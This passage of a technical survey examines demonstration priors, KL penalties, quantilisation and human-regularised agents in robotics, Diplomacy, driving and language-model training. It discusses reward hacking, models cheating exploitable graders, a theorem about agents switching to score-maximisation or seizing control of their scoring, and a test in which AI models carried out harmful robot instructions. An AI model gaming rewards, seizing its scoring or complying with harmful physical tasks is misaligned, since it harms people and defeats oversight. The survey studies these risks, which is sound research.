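A window that long would also penalise combinations that the designer wants. In the strike task, with a window of 150 frames (five seconds), the ten-step join between walking and punching falls within 158 overlapping windows, and no clip shows a walk and a punch together. If an ideal discriminator gives each of these windows 0, the penalty for the join rises from 3.75 to 59, and the character needs about six seconds after the hit to make up for it, instead of 0.4. To keep the task worthwhile, the designer would have to record people walking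 up to targets from many distances and punching them. A real network would penalise the join less, because it gives partial credit to similar movements, but a longer window would still require the recordings to cover more of what the agent may do.

Adding the surroundings to the discriminator's inputs has a similar drawback. A discriminator that received the positions of nearby people could learn that demonstrators don't walk into them. But the recordings would then have to include other people and their positions, so a clip of someone walking alone in a studio wouldn't help. The designer also could no longer use the same unlabelled clips for every task.

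Engineers often account for a robot's surroundings outside the motion prior. The reference gait that Han and colleagues use depends only on the commanded velocity and the phase of the step, so a robot approaching a staircase has the same reference as one on a flat floor at the same commanded velocity. Separate rewards penalise stumbling and stepping on edges.

The context-aware prior of Mo and colleagues takes the situation into account, but it favours whichever clips help with the task. In the strike task, it would presumably learn that punching clips are relevant when a target is within reach. That would make the punch more natural but would not restrict what the character hits.

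### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

Another approach is to work out which constraints the demonstrator was obeying. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, assume that the demonstrator's path does the task at least as efficiently as any slightly different path that the unknown constraints allow. If the demonstrator passes up a more efficient option, a constraint probably ruled it out.

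A one-dimensional example shows how this works. A person prefers to walk at speed γ and pays a cost of (v − γ)² for walking at speed v, but must stay at or below an unknown limit θ. At the best permitted speed, these conditions hold:

$$2(v-\gamma)+\lambda=0,\qquad \lambda\,(v-\theta)=0,\qquad \lambda\ge 0,\qquad v\le\theta$$

They are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, a standard test for solutions to constrained problems. The multiplier λ measures how strongly the limit restricts the person, and it can be positive only if the person is walking exactly at the limit.

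Now suppose that the recording shows a walk at 1.2 m/s, and we want to know whether 1.5 m/s is allowed.

| Preferred speed | What the conditions imply | Is 1.5 m/s allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 2 m/s | λ = 1.6, so the limit is 1.2 m/s | No |
| Known to be 1.2 m/s | λ = 0, so the limit is 1.2 m/s or anything above | Unsure |
| Unknown | Both explanations fit | Unsure |

The recording is the same in all three rows, and it never shows anyone walking at 1.5 m/s. That absence is evidence of a rule only in the first row, where we know the person wanted to go faster. A discriminator trained on the recording has no information about the person's preference, so it can't distinguish the three cases.

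Chou and colleagues do this for much larger problems, including a robot arm with seven joints and a quadrotor. To check a state, their program searches for constraints that would explain all the demonstrations, first assuming that the state is forbidden and then that it is allowed. If only one search succeeds, the program classifies the state accordingly, and if both do, the state's classification remains uncertain. The method can also estimate the demonstrator's costs together with the constraints, and a relaxed version handles demonstrators who are only roughly optimal.

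In the strike task, no clip shows a person walking to a target and punching it, and none shows a person punching a bystander. The designers wanted the first and would presumably object to the second, but the agent cannot learn that difference from the clips. It would need recordings in which hitting or shoving a bystander would have helped the demonstrator, who instead took a longer way round. Choosing the longer route despite that advantage would reveal a rule against hitting or shoving bystanders.

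The method can only learn constraints expressed in quantities that someone has chosen, so it can't learn a rule about keeping away from people if nobody recorded where the people were. The demonstrators also have to obey every rule, because the method treats whatever they do as safe. And a detour round one side of a forbidden area may show where that side is but leave the position of the far side uncertain.

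In return, the designer gets a planner that can keep to the states the program has found to be safe, which a style reward doesn't offer. Chou and colleagues prefer constraints to penalties because a penalty can allow violations, and they note that different tasks often share the same safety constraints even when their cost functions differ.

The planner still needs a rule for the unsure states. If it avoids them all, the robot again treats everything undemonstrated as forbidden and may avoid a harmless staircase. If it enters them freely, the constraints protect only against dangers that some demonstrator visibly avoided. The data can't settle this, so the designer has to decide, perhaps by asking a person about the states that matter most for the task.

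### Where goals and movement are decided

In some robots directed by language models, one program chooses the goal and another controls the movement. In *Claude plays robotics*, a study for Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) connected language models to several robots in different ways. In one setup, the model steered a four-legged robot using images from a forward-facing camera. It sent a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate to a pretrained gait policy, which turned them into leg movements.

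The division exists partly because the models are too slow to control the joints in real time. Berman and colleagues estimate that this would take about 83 decisions a second, while the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, even without extended reasoning. When the researchers paused the simulator between decisions, the models still mostly failed to control the joints directly, and none got a G1 humanoid up from the floor. With the gait policy, the best model scored 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation and spatial reasoning tasks.

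In a system like this, a motion prior would belong in the gait policy, which receives only three numbers. Those numbers can be the same whether the robot is walking to a table marked with a blue X, as in one of the tests, or towards a person who has asked it to keep away. At 0.5 m/s the robot covers 1.25 to 2.5 metres between commands, so if someone steps into its path within that distance, any reaction has to come from the lower level.

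Berman and colleagues also had language models supervise a vision-language-action model that moved a robot arm. Newer models were better at recognising when a proposed action would fail, and less likely to accept every proposal. Unlike a motion prior, a supervisor like this can consider the purpose of a movement. But the test was about completing tasks, and recognising that a grasp will miss is a different skill from recognising that the robot shouldn't grasp the object at all.

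Language models have since improved at directing humanoids. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test from November in which language models controlled a simulated G1 on ten tasks. After five practice episodes per task, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 new episodes and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model reached the goal in every navigation episode, but none got any laundry into the washing machine.

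The success conditions describe results, such as a box resting on the right shelf with the robot's hands away from it. A few also limit side effects. The robot may spill at most 20% of the water when it waters the plants, and it has to walk to its goal without moving a package. Someone had to write these limits into the tasks. A prior on body motion could hardly have supplied them, because neither the water nor the package is part of the body.

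RoboHarm, which the independent evaluation group Robocurve published in September 2026, is a direct test of harmful goals. *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, describes the design. Three models controlled a real two-armed robot, and each had 20 trials on each of five instructions: stab a baby doll, put a can of compressed air on a stove, push a screwdriver into a toaster, drop a power bank into a pan of water, and mix bleach with ammonia, which produces toxic gas.

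In *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted the task in 97% of its trials and completed about 60%, while Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 80% and completed 34%. Only 22 of the 300 trials ended in explicit refusals, and 20 of those were one model refusing one task. Since Fable refused 20% of its trials and Astra 2%, Fable must have refused one of the five instructions every time and never refused the other four.

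The third model, MolmoAct2, is a vision-language-action model built for robots. It never refused, but it completed only 6% of the tasks. It scored low because it lacked skill, so a more capable version could easily do more harm.

RoboHarm didn't test motion priors, but its tasks show how little a motion prior could do to prevent harm. Apart from the stabbing, the tasks mostly involve picking up, carrying, putting down and pouring, which a household robot also needs to do to put away shopping or water plants. Popular AI concludes that robots need hard physical limits as well as models that refuse. A limit on speed or force might make the stabbing less dangerous, but it wouldn't stop a robot from slowly and gently lowering a power bank into a pan of water.

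## Does a demonstration prior still hold against a more capable optimiser?

A demonstration prior probably won't hold against a more capable optimiser if the prior is a learned model of the demonstrator and the agent can depart from it by a fixed amount. A careful model gives a little probability to simple acts that the demonstrator would never choose, and a better optimiser is more likely to find the ones that earn high reward. In theory, an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure would avoid this problem, but no one has a practical way to build one yet. Some language model developers have dropped the penalty for departing from the prior in at least part of their training.

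### Close to the model, far from the person

Keeping an agent close to a base policy can protect against a faulty task reward only if the base policy itself behaves acceptably. Ideally the base policy would be a trusted person, but it is usually a network trained to predict what trusted people do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this substitution can undo the protection.

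Training an imitator on a person's actions makes the KL divergence of the person from the imitator small. The imitator must then give reasonable probability to everything the person does, but it is penalised little for also giving some to things the person never does. The limit on the agent applies to the divergence of the agent from the imitator. Because KL divergence obeys no triangle inequality, keeping both divergences small does not guarantee that the agent is close to the person.

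Suppose a person never shoves anyone who is in the way, but the imitator gives shoving a 1% probability and the agent copies the imitator exactly.

| Comparison | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Person from imitator | −ln 0.99, or 0.01 |
| Agent from imitator | 0 |
| Agent from person | infinite |

Switching to the chi-squared divergence wouldn't help here, because the agent and the imitator are identical, so any divergence between them is zero. A KL limit of ln(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), would also let the agent shove every time when the imitator does so only 1% of the time.

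### A one-time price for leaving

The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that predicts a person's actions by Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that might be generating them. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations start with more weight, and each program then gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts. The agent maximises a score that captures only part of what its designers want. Cohen and colleagues assume that a nearly perfect score would be dangerous, for example because the surest way to get one is to seize control of the scoring.

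The proof constructs a rival for every explanation of the person's behaviour:

1. Take any program that predicts the person's actions.
2. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until some event E happens for the first time. From then on, it predicts actions that nearly maximise the agent's score.
3. The variant is longer by Δ bits, the code needed to describe the event, the score and the search for high-scoring actions.
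4. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no demonstration can favour one over the other. The variant keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight.
5. When E does happen, the imitator therefore gives a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ) to the person maximising the score from then on.

An agent that starts maximising the score at that moment has a divergence from the imitator of at most

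$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\le\Delta\ln 2,\qquad \Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi_t)+d$$

Here π is the agent's policy and ξ the imitator. K stands for the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the score and d is a constant for the search code. The remaining term covers a number that tells the search when to stop: the target score v times ξ_t, the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. (The published bound has a larger constant, which doesn't affect the argument.)

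The bound contains no term for the person's character or the length of the agent's future. If Δ is 1,000 bits, the switch uses at most 693 nats in total, or 0.0007 nats per action over a million actions. The agent can save its whole budget for the switch by imitating perfectly until E occurs.

The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it. A weak optimiser might never find it, and its designers could mistake that failure for evidence that the limit works.

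### Why more demonstrations barely help

The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in the bound either. More data can help only by including more of the simple events, so that the events still unprecedented take longer to describe. This effect is very weak. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity.

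Their proof uses the clock, because each time step is an event that has never happened before. After a billion steps, the next power of two is step 2³⁰. Describing it requires only the exponent, which takes about five bits, plus a fixed overhead. After a billion billion steps, the next power of two is 2⁶⁰, and the exponent takes about six bits. Squaring the amount of data therefore makes the simplest new event of this kind about one bit more complex.

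No sensible network would predict that a person's behaviour will change at step 2³⁰, so the clock is mainly a device for the proof. Cohen and colleagues draw a more realistic parallel with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Other limits on how far an agent departs from its base policy can be worse than a KL limit. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. With a limit of 0.1, the agent can move ten percentage points of probability onto whatever scores highest, even if the base policy is the trusted person and that person would never do it. A finite KL limit at least rules out acts to which the base policy gives zero probability.

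### A teacher that stopped talking

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy on top of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that was then nearly state of the art and is now far behind. The trained policy wrote a teacher's lines in a chat, while plain Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the base policy. After each student reply, a small classifier rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the teacher's reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

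The usual fixed penalty per token didn't work. Once the agent found a high-scoring strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. The experiment therefore used a hard limit built into the network, a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole episode.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty student reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silent exchanges are short. If a friendly exchange takes 40 tokens and earns 0.9, while a silent one takes 8, an episode has room for six friendly exchanges worth 5.4 or 32 silent ones worth 16. The policy used most of its nats in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence because the transcript already showed two people not talking, so staying silent used almost no more nats. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing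 to fit in more turns, which again used nats roughly once. Ten nats weren't enough for all of this, and the policy produced silence only some of the time.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10 nats | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20 nats | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
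| 10 nats and 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

Doubling the episode length without raising the budget halved the average divergence per token. Yet the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise engineers to watch the total divergence over an episode instead of the average per token.

The experiment supports part of the theory. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent can always do something that the base model does once in about 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers repeatedly ignore a student in even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations, so the agent is probably further from real teachers than from Mixtral. That's plausible, but they didn't measure it, and web text probably contains enough broken transcripts and blank templates to explain some of the silence. They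 also acknowledge that silence is simple for reasons other than maximising the reward, so the link between high reward and simplicity remains untested. The sample was also small, with three runs at each budget after they discarded a fourth 10-nat run that had learned too little.

### From an ideal imitator to networks and robots

No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly. Cohen and colleagues think it is still informative about neural networks, citing an argument by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever that networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. But even a network with that preference may be confidently wrong in a new situation, where the ideal imitator would spread its probability over many possible actions. The theorem is therefore more useful as a warning about what a strong optimiser might find than as an estimate of what a given budget allows.

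There is even less evidence about movement. Cohen and colleagues tested only a language model, and there seems to be no later test of the argument on simulated characters or robots. The amount of history a policy receives is probably an important difference from text. Mixtral receives the whole transcript, so past silence makes further silence likely. Many motion policies receive only the current state or a brief history, so they would incur the penalty for an odd movement again at every step.

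Suppose that the base policy picks a joint target from a bell curve, and the agent uses a curve of the same width centred five standard deviations away. This uses 12.5 nats per step, so a budget of 20 nats runs out at the second step. In a posture that no clip shows, the base policy's curve might be ten times as wide. If the agent's curve stays the same, it then uses about 1.9 nats per step and the budget lasts ten steps, which is a third of a second at 30 steps per second.

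The body can act as a kind of memory, though. A robot on the floor will still be there a moment later, and a base policy that has learned from people lying down will predict that it stays down. There is a hint of this in PULSE, the controller whose random motion tends to stay in whatever behaviour it began with. Reaching such a state may require a large departure from the base policy, even though little is needed to remain there.

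With AMP, a capable agent may not even need a loophole, because a large enough task reward outweighs the style reward.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base policy with a more pessimistic imitator. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) introduced this imitator for a different purpose. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all its models of the person. The pessimistic one keeps the most credible models and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person to choose.

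With three credible models of someone whose way is blocked:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step aside | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Wait | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Shove | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

The averaging imitator shoves 1% of the time. The pessimistic imitator asks for help 11% of the time and never shoves, because model C rules out shoving.

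The guarantee holds as long as one of the credible models is exactly right, because the lowest probability any of them gives an action then can't exceed the person's own probability of taking it. An agent's divergence from the pessimistic imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a KL limit on the first also limits the second. If the person never shoves, any policy that sometimes does has infinite divergence. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as moving from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

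A parameter α determines which models count as credible. The imitator ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. If the correct model starts with weight w, the chance that it ever drops out is at most α/w. A smaller α is safer but leads to more requests for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite expected sum over an unlimited lifetime, so the requests become rare.

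In a simulated example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, each of whom leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator has 531,441 possible models of the agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, or roughly 4% of the occasions when a client needed a recommendation, and no client left. This is far better than the theorem guarantees. With equal starting weights and α = 10⁻¹⁴, the limit on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, even though 32,768 steps can't produce a sum above 32,768. The safety guarantee is much tighter, because the correct model has at most about a five-in-a-billion chance of ever dropping out.

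This design needs too much computation to implement in full, and a group of separately trained networks is only a rough substitute, which Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse where a catastrophe is possible. The design also requires one of the models to match the person exactly, which no model of a real person will do. Engineers have to choose α without knowing w. Even a perfect version would keep the agent from using strategies no person would ever use, which limits how far it could surpass people.

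A robot that takes 30 actions a second and asks 11% of the time would ask about three questions a second, and it can't wait for an answer in the middle of a stride. It might be more practical to ask about slower decisions, such as whether to enter a room.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies pessimism to the reward instead, training a reward model that avoids overrating unfamiliar answers. Language models did much better with a KL penalty when trained with an ordinary reward model, but better without the penalty when trained with the pessimistic one. This removes one reason for the penalty, but the result depends on the reward model being pessimistic in every situation the agent reaches.

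### Choosing among the better demonstrations

Quantilisation, proposed by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), limits how much more likely an agent is than the demonstrator to take any given action. In MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantiliser ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If q is 10%, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as in the trusted distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times as large, and both limits rise to 100 times if q is 1%.

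To compare this with a KL budget, suppose a shove gets the highest score and demonstrators shove once in 10,000 attempts. Picking from the top share q has a KL divergence of ln(1/q) from the demonstrators. The last column shows how often an agent could shove if it spent the same divergence entirely on shoving:

| Share the agent picks from | KL divergence (nats) | Shoves, quantiliser | Shoves, KL budget |
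|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 0.1% | 32% |
| Top 1% | 4.6 | 1% | 57% |
| Top 0.1% | 6.9 | 10% | 80% |

A KL budget limits the agent's average departure from the imitator, but the agent can concentrate that departure on one high-reward act. Quantilisation limits how much more likely each act can become, so an agent that picks from the top 10% of the imitator's actions can make no act more than ten times as likely. This doesn't correct the imitator's errors. If the person never shoves but the imitator gives shoving a 1% probability, quantilisation can raise that to 10%. The limit also has to apply to whole plans. If the agent quantilises each decision separately at 10%, a particular pair of decisions can become 100 times as likely, and a particular series of ten can become ten billion times as likely.

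Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilisation on a movement task with a deliberately bad reward. A simulated one-legged hopper earned reward for leaning forward, while its true score depended on how far it travelled and how long it stayed up. The demonstrations were 3,835 attempts that Carey and a student controlled by hand. An agent trained on the reward leaned forward and fell over. A quantiliser, trained to imitate only the top 1% of attempts ranked by lean (about 38), clearly beat both that agent and a network that imitated every attempt. Quantilisers that imitated a larger share of the attempts did little better than the network that imitated them all. On two other tasks, a car in a valley and a pinball game, quantilisers beat the reward-trained agents but did somewhat worse than plain imitation.

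Success on the hopper depended on the lucky fact that people who leaned more also tended to travel further. Carey proves that quantilisation gives the best guarantee when the reward may overstate the agent's performance, but that plain imitation or plain optimisation gives a better one when the reward may understate it.

Quantilisation also requires a trustworthy distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is probably safe without inspecting each one, but leaves open where trusted distributions come from. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting how strongly an agent optimises restricts all its planning, good and bad, so the protection probably isn't worth the lost planning ability.

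### KL penalties in current language-model training

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models were trained with a KL penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents this penalty as typical of training from human feedback, where the base policy is often the model from before this training.

Developers have since split over whether to keep the KL penalty, especially when training on tasks where a program can check the answer. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) calls the penalty "ubiquitous". *Olmo 3* (2025), published the same month, describes dropping it as common practice and reports no over-optimisation (a rising reward while the model gets worse at what its designers want) as a result. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty but varies its strength by subject, and finds that mathematics can benefit from a weak one or none. *SpatialThinker*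 (2025), which trains a model to reason about images, reports the best results with a small KL penalty. Removing it lowered performance, and a chi-squared penalty did worse than no penalty on several subtasks. Developers who don't publish their recipes may do something else.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that the KL penalty slows learning and may not improve the result, but without it a model can more easily exploit a learned reward or another model acting as judge. They replace it with a penalty on sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change to an answer causes a large change in score. The new penalty beat the KL penalty across their experiments, but they don't show that it stops training from settling on a wrong answer when small changes to that answer barely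 affect its score.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that when answers either pass or fail, and the KL penalty shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches the original model restricted to answers that pass. This limit is a quantiliser whose q is the share of the original model's answers that pass. If the original model solves a problem honestly 10% of the time and cheats its way past the checker 0.1% of the time, the limiting policy cheats in about 1% of its answers. With no penalty, a policy that always passes by cheating scores as well as one that always passes without cheating.

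Real training doesn't reliably reach that ideal. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a small model trained without regularisation on programming problems with an exploitable grader ended up cheating 49.8% of the time. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the cheating, but mostly by suppressing learning, and accuracy stayed within 3 points of its starting value. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) reports that models trained without the penalty did better on problems similar to the training set but collapsed on much harder ones.

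The nearest recent parallel to the silent teacher comes from *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), which studies models rewarded for agreeing with the majority of their own answers. The paper argues that when a penalty is summed over tokens, a model incurs the least penalty by leaving its long reasoning alone and changing only the short final answer. The model can then agree with itself every time, whether or not the answer is right, while most of its text stays close to the original.

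## What happened when capable agents were trained to stay close to human behaviour?

Staying close to human behaviour helped agents most when their results depended on how people act. In the board game Diplomacy and in simulated driving, agents that had practised only with copies of themselves learned habits that worked with the copies but did badly with humans. Penalising agents for departing from a model of human behaviour fixed much of this problem with little loss in task performance. In robot manipulation, where no partner has to anticipate the robot, success rates rose sharply when one group dropped such a penalty. One simulated robot learned to push objects instead of grasping them as its demonstrations had shown.

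### The exponential rule

In Diplomacy, seven players fight over 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Everyone moves at once, and a unit can support another player's unit, so players need allies even though only one can win. The studies described here used a version without messages, so players could signal only through their moves.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a planning method called piKL. On each turn it looks for the policy π that maximises

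$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$$

Q(a) is the expected score after action a, τ is a base policy that predicts human moves, and λ sets the price of departing from it. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another must gain nothing, so Q(a) − λ ln(π(a)/τ(a)) has the same value for every action. Solving for π(a) gives

$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

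The agent starts from the human probability of each action and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's value. Suppose there are two actions, and the one that humans rarely choose is worth 1 more than the other. The agent then chooses the rare action this often:

| λ | Humans choose it 1% of the time | Humans choose it once in a million times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.0003% |
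| 0.5 | 7% | 0.0007% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | almost 100% | 99.8% |

The change is abrupt because halving λ squares the exponential factor. Rarity also gives limited protection. The 1% action becomes the agent's most likely action when λ falls below 0.22, and the one-in-a-million action does so below 0.07, so an action 10,000 times rarer needs a λ only about a third as large. The penalty still keeps growing as an action becomes rarer, whereas the style reward that an AMP character can lose has a fixed limit.

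In Diplomacy, the value of a move depends on what the other six players do. The program therefore repeats the calculation many times for all seven players, updating each action's average value against the moves the others have tried. The early rounds use a softened version of the rule.

### Human-like planning in games

Jacob and colleagues tested several values of λ, measuring how often each agent predicted the moves in 226 human games and how well it scored over 700 games against six copies of the human imitator. At λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human moves as accurately as the imitator and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than planning without the penalty and predicted human moves about 6% more accurately. In games among a mixed pool of agents, the advantage over the best unpenalised planner was small (32.9% of the score compared with 31.3%, each with a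 standard error of 0.7 points).

Even the unpenalised planners relied on human data. On each turn they considered at most 30 candidate moves per player, all drawn from the imitator, so they could rarely choose a move that people would hardly ever make. DORA, an agent trained by self-play without human data, correctly predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

Chess and Go are purely competitive, so an agent can win without following anyone's conventions. Jacob and colleagues found that in these games, some planning made an imitator more humanlike as well as stronger. A network trained to imitate chess players rated 1900 to 1999 predicted 53.2% of such players' moves. Adding a search that stayed fairly close to the network raised this to 54.3%, and loosening the search further lowered it to 52.4%. With some settings, the searching agent won over 90% of games against the plain imitator while still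 predicting human moves better. People plan ahead, and an imitator trained only on their moves captures this imperfectly, so an agent that departs a little from the imitator can be more like the people it was trained on.

### A tournament with 62 people

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used a version of piKL in self-play training as well as in planning. Each simulated player draws its λ from a range instead of using a single value, so the agent practises with players who follow human habits to different degrees. Two of the resulting agents, called Diplodocus, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six humans, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was.

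DORA and BRBot also took part. BRBot was trained to do as well as possible against the human imitator, with no penalty on its own moves. A fifth agent, DNVI, played only against other programs. Its training started from the human imitator but did not penalise drifting away from it. Seven equal players would each average 14.3%.

| Agent | λ for simulated players in training | Score with humans | Score among programs |
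|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 0.01 and 0.1 | 27% | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 0.0001 and 0.1 | 26% | 29% |
| BRBot | 0 for itself, very large for the others | 23% | 18% |
| DNVI | no penalty, human starting point | not entered | 15% |
| DORA | no penalty, no human data | 13% | 13% |

Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, Diplodocus-High ranked first, Diplodocus-Low third and DORA 32nd. The tournament scores have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so they clearly separate Diplodocus from DORA but not from BRBot or the best humans.

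DORA struggled in games with six humans largely because it misjudged them, not because it lacked skill at the game. The same method had reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy, also without human data. Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them. One noted that DORA, playing France, attacked Italy when Italy was its only ally, and that in another game it kept expecting Russia not to attack. All three chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about which Diplodocus agent it was, and one called Diplodocus-Low very weak.

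The human term restricted Diplodocus's own moves less than this success might suggest. After the first turn, the agent assumed that the other players had values of λ between 0.0001 and 0.1, but it chose its own moves with λ = 0.0001. Scores run from 0 to 1, and at that λ an advantage of just 0.001 in expected score has the same effect as an advantage of 1 at λ = 0.1. Ignoring the softening in the planner, it raises an action's probability from 1% to 99.6%. Jacob and colleagues also proved a limit on how far piKL's average policy can end up from the base policy. With a maximum score of 1, the limit approaches 1/λ nats, which is 10 at λ = 0.1 but 10,000 at λ = 0.0001, too high to rule out practically anything.

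Diplodocus still played in a fairly human way, partly because its candidate moves came from a network trained with stronger penalties. But much of the benefit of human data probably came from predicting the other players and judging how the game would continue. Human play is also a poor guide to good conduct in Diplomacy, since turning on an ally is a normal move for human players.

### Driving among recorded humans

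Driving also depends on shared conventions. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained simulated cars on 200 short traffic scenes recorded by Waymo. A car earned a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and nothing otherwise, and the simulator removed any car that crashed or left the road. One version added a small penalty for behaving differently from a model that had learned to imitate human drivers from 30 minutes of recordings.

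They then tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes in two ways. In self-play, the policy controlled every car. In replay, it controlled one randomly chosen car while the others repeated their recorded movements.

| Policy | Goal reached, self-play | Goal reached, replay | Collisions, replay | Off the road, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human imitator alone | 49% | 44% | 14% | 19% |
| Self-play without penalty | 86% | 67% | 27% | 7% |
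| Self-play with penalty | 87% | 76% | 15% | 9% |

The penalty roughly halved collisions with recorded traffic and raised goal completion by nine percentage points. On the training scenes, it reduced the average distance from the human drivers' paths by 60%. Off-road driving increased slightly, and it rose further when Cornelisse and Vinitsky strengthened the penalty. They attribute the further rise to the agents copying some of the imitator's bad actions, although the agents ignored most of them.

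Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used far more practice in a sequel, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They trained each policy on 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The reward now also subtracted 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. They compared these policies with SMART, a leading imitation method trained on 52 days of human driving, in replay tests on 10,000 new scenes. The realism score measures how closely the distribution of movements matches the recordings, and a higher score means more human-like driving.

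| Policy | Arrived safely | At-fault collisions | Off the road | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 96.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.680 |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human data | 96.8% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.725 |
| SMART | 65.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.755 |

The human term cut at-fault collisions by two thirds but more than doubled the rate of leaving the road, so the share of safe arrivals hardly changed. The remaining collisions were much less severe. The share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, above which serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. SMART drove most like the recordings but arrived safely least often, so realism alone is a poor measure of safety.

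Part of the improvement came from slower driving. Cars trained without the human term finished in 38 steps on average, or 3.8 seconds, while those trained with it took 64. The discount factor of 0.99 per step makes an early arrival worth more, so arriving after 64 steps is worth 0.99⁶⁴, or 0.53, compared with 0.68 after 38. Driving at a human pace therefore reduced the value of arriving by about 23%. Designers would accept that loss to keep cars from racing through traffic, and the human data supplied this preference, which the reward had left out.

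Reward terms can supply such preferences too. Cornelisse and colleagues cite GIGAFLOW, an earlier self-play system that drove naturally and cautiously but needed nine individually tuned terms. Another option is to use a stronger imitation model. *SPACeR* (2025) kept self-play close to a large pretrained driving model. Its policies were more realistic than those from earlier self-play and about 50 times smaller than the leading imitation models.

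The recorded drivers in all these tests can't react, so if the controlled car brakes early, the one behind may drive into it. The 2026 study therefore separates at-fault collisions from the rest and also tests the cars among simple reactive drivers, but neither study tested its cars among real people. The at-fault rate with the human term rose to between 2.1% and 2.8% on 200 especially difficult scenes.

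### The direction of the penalty

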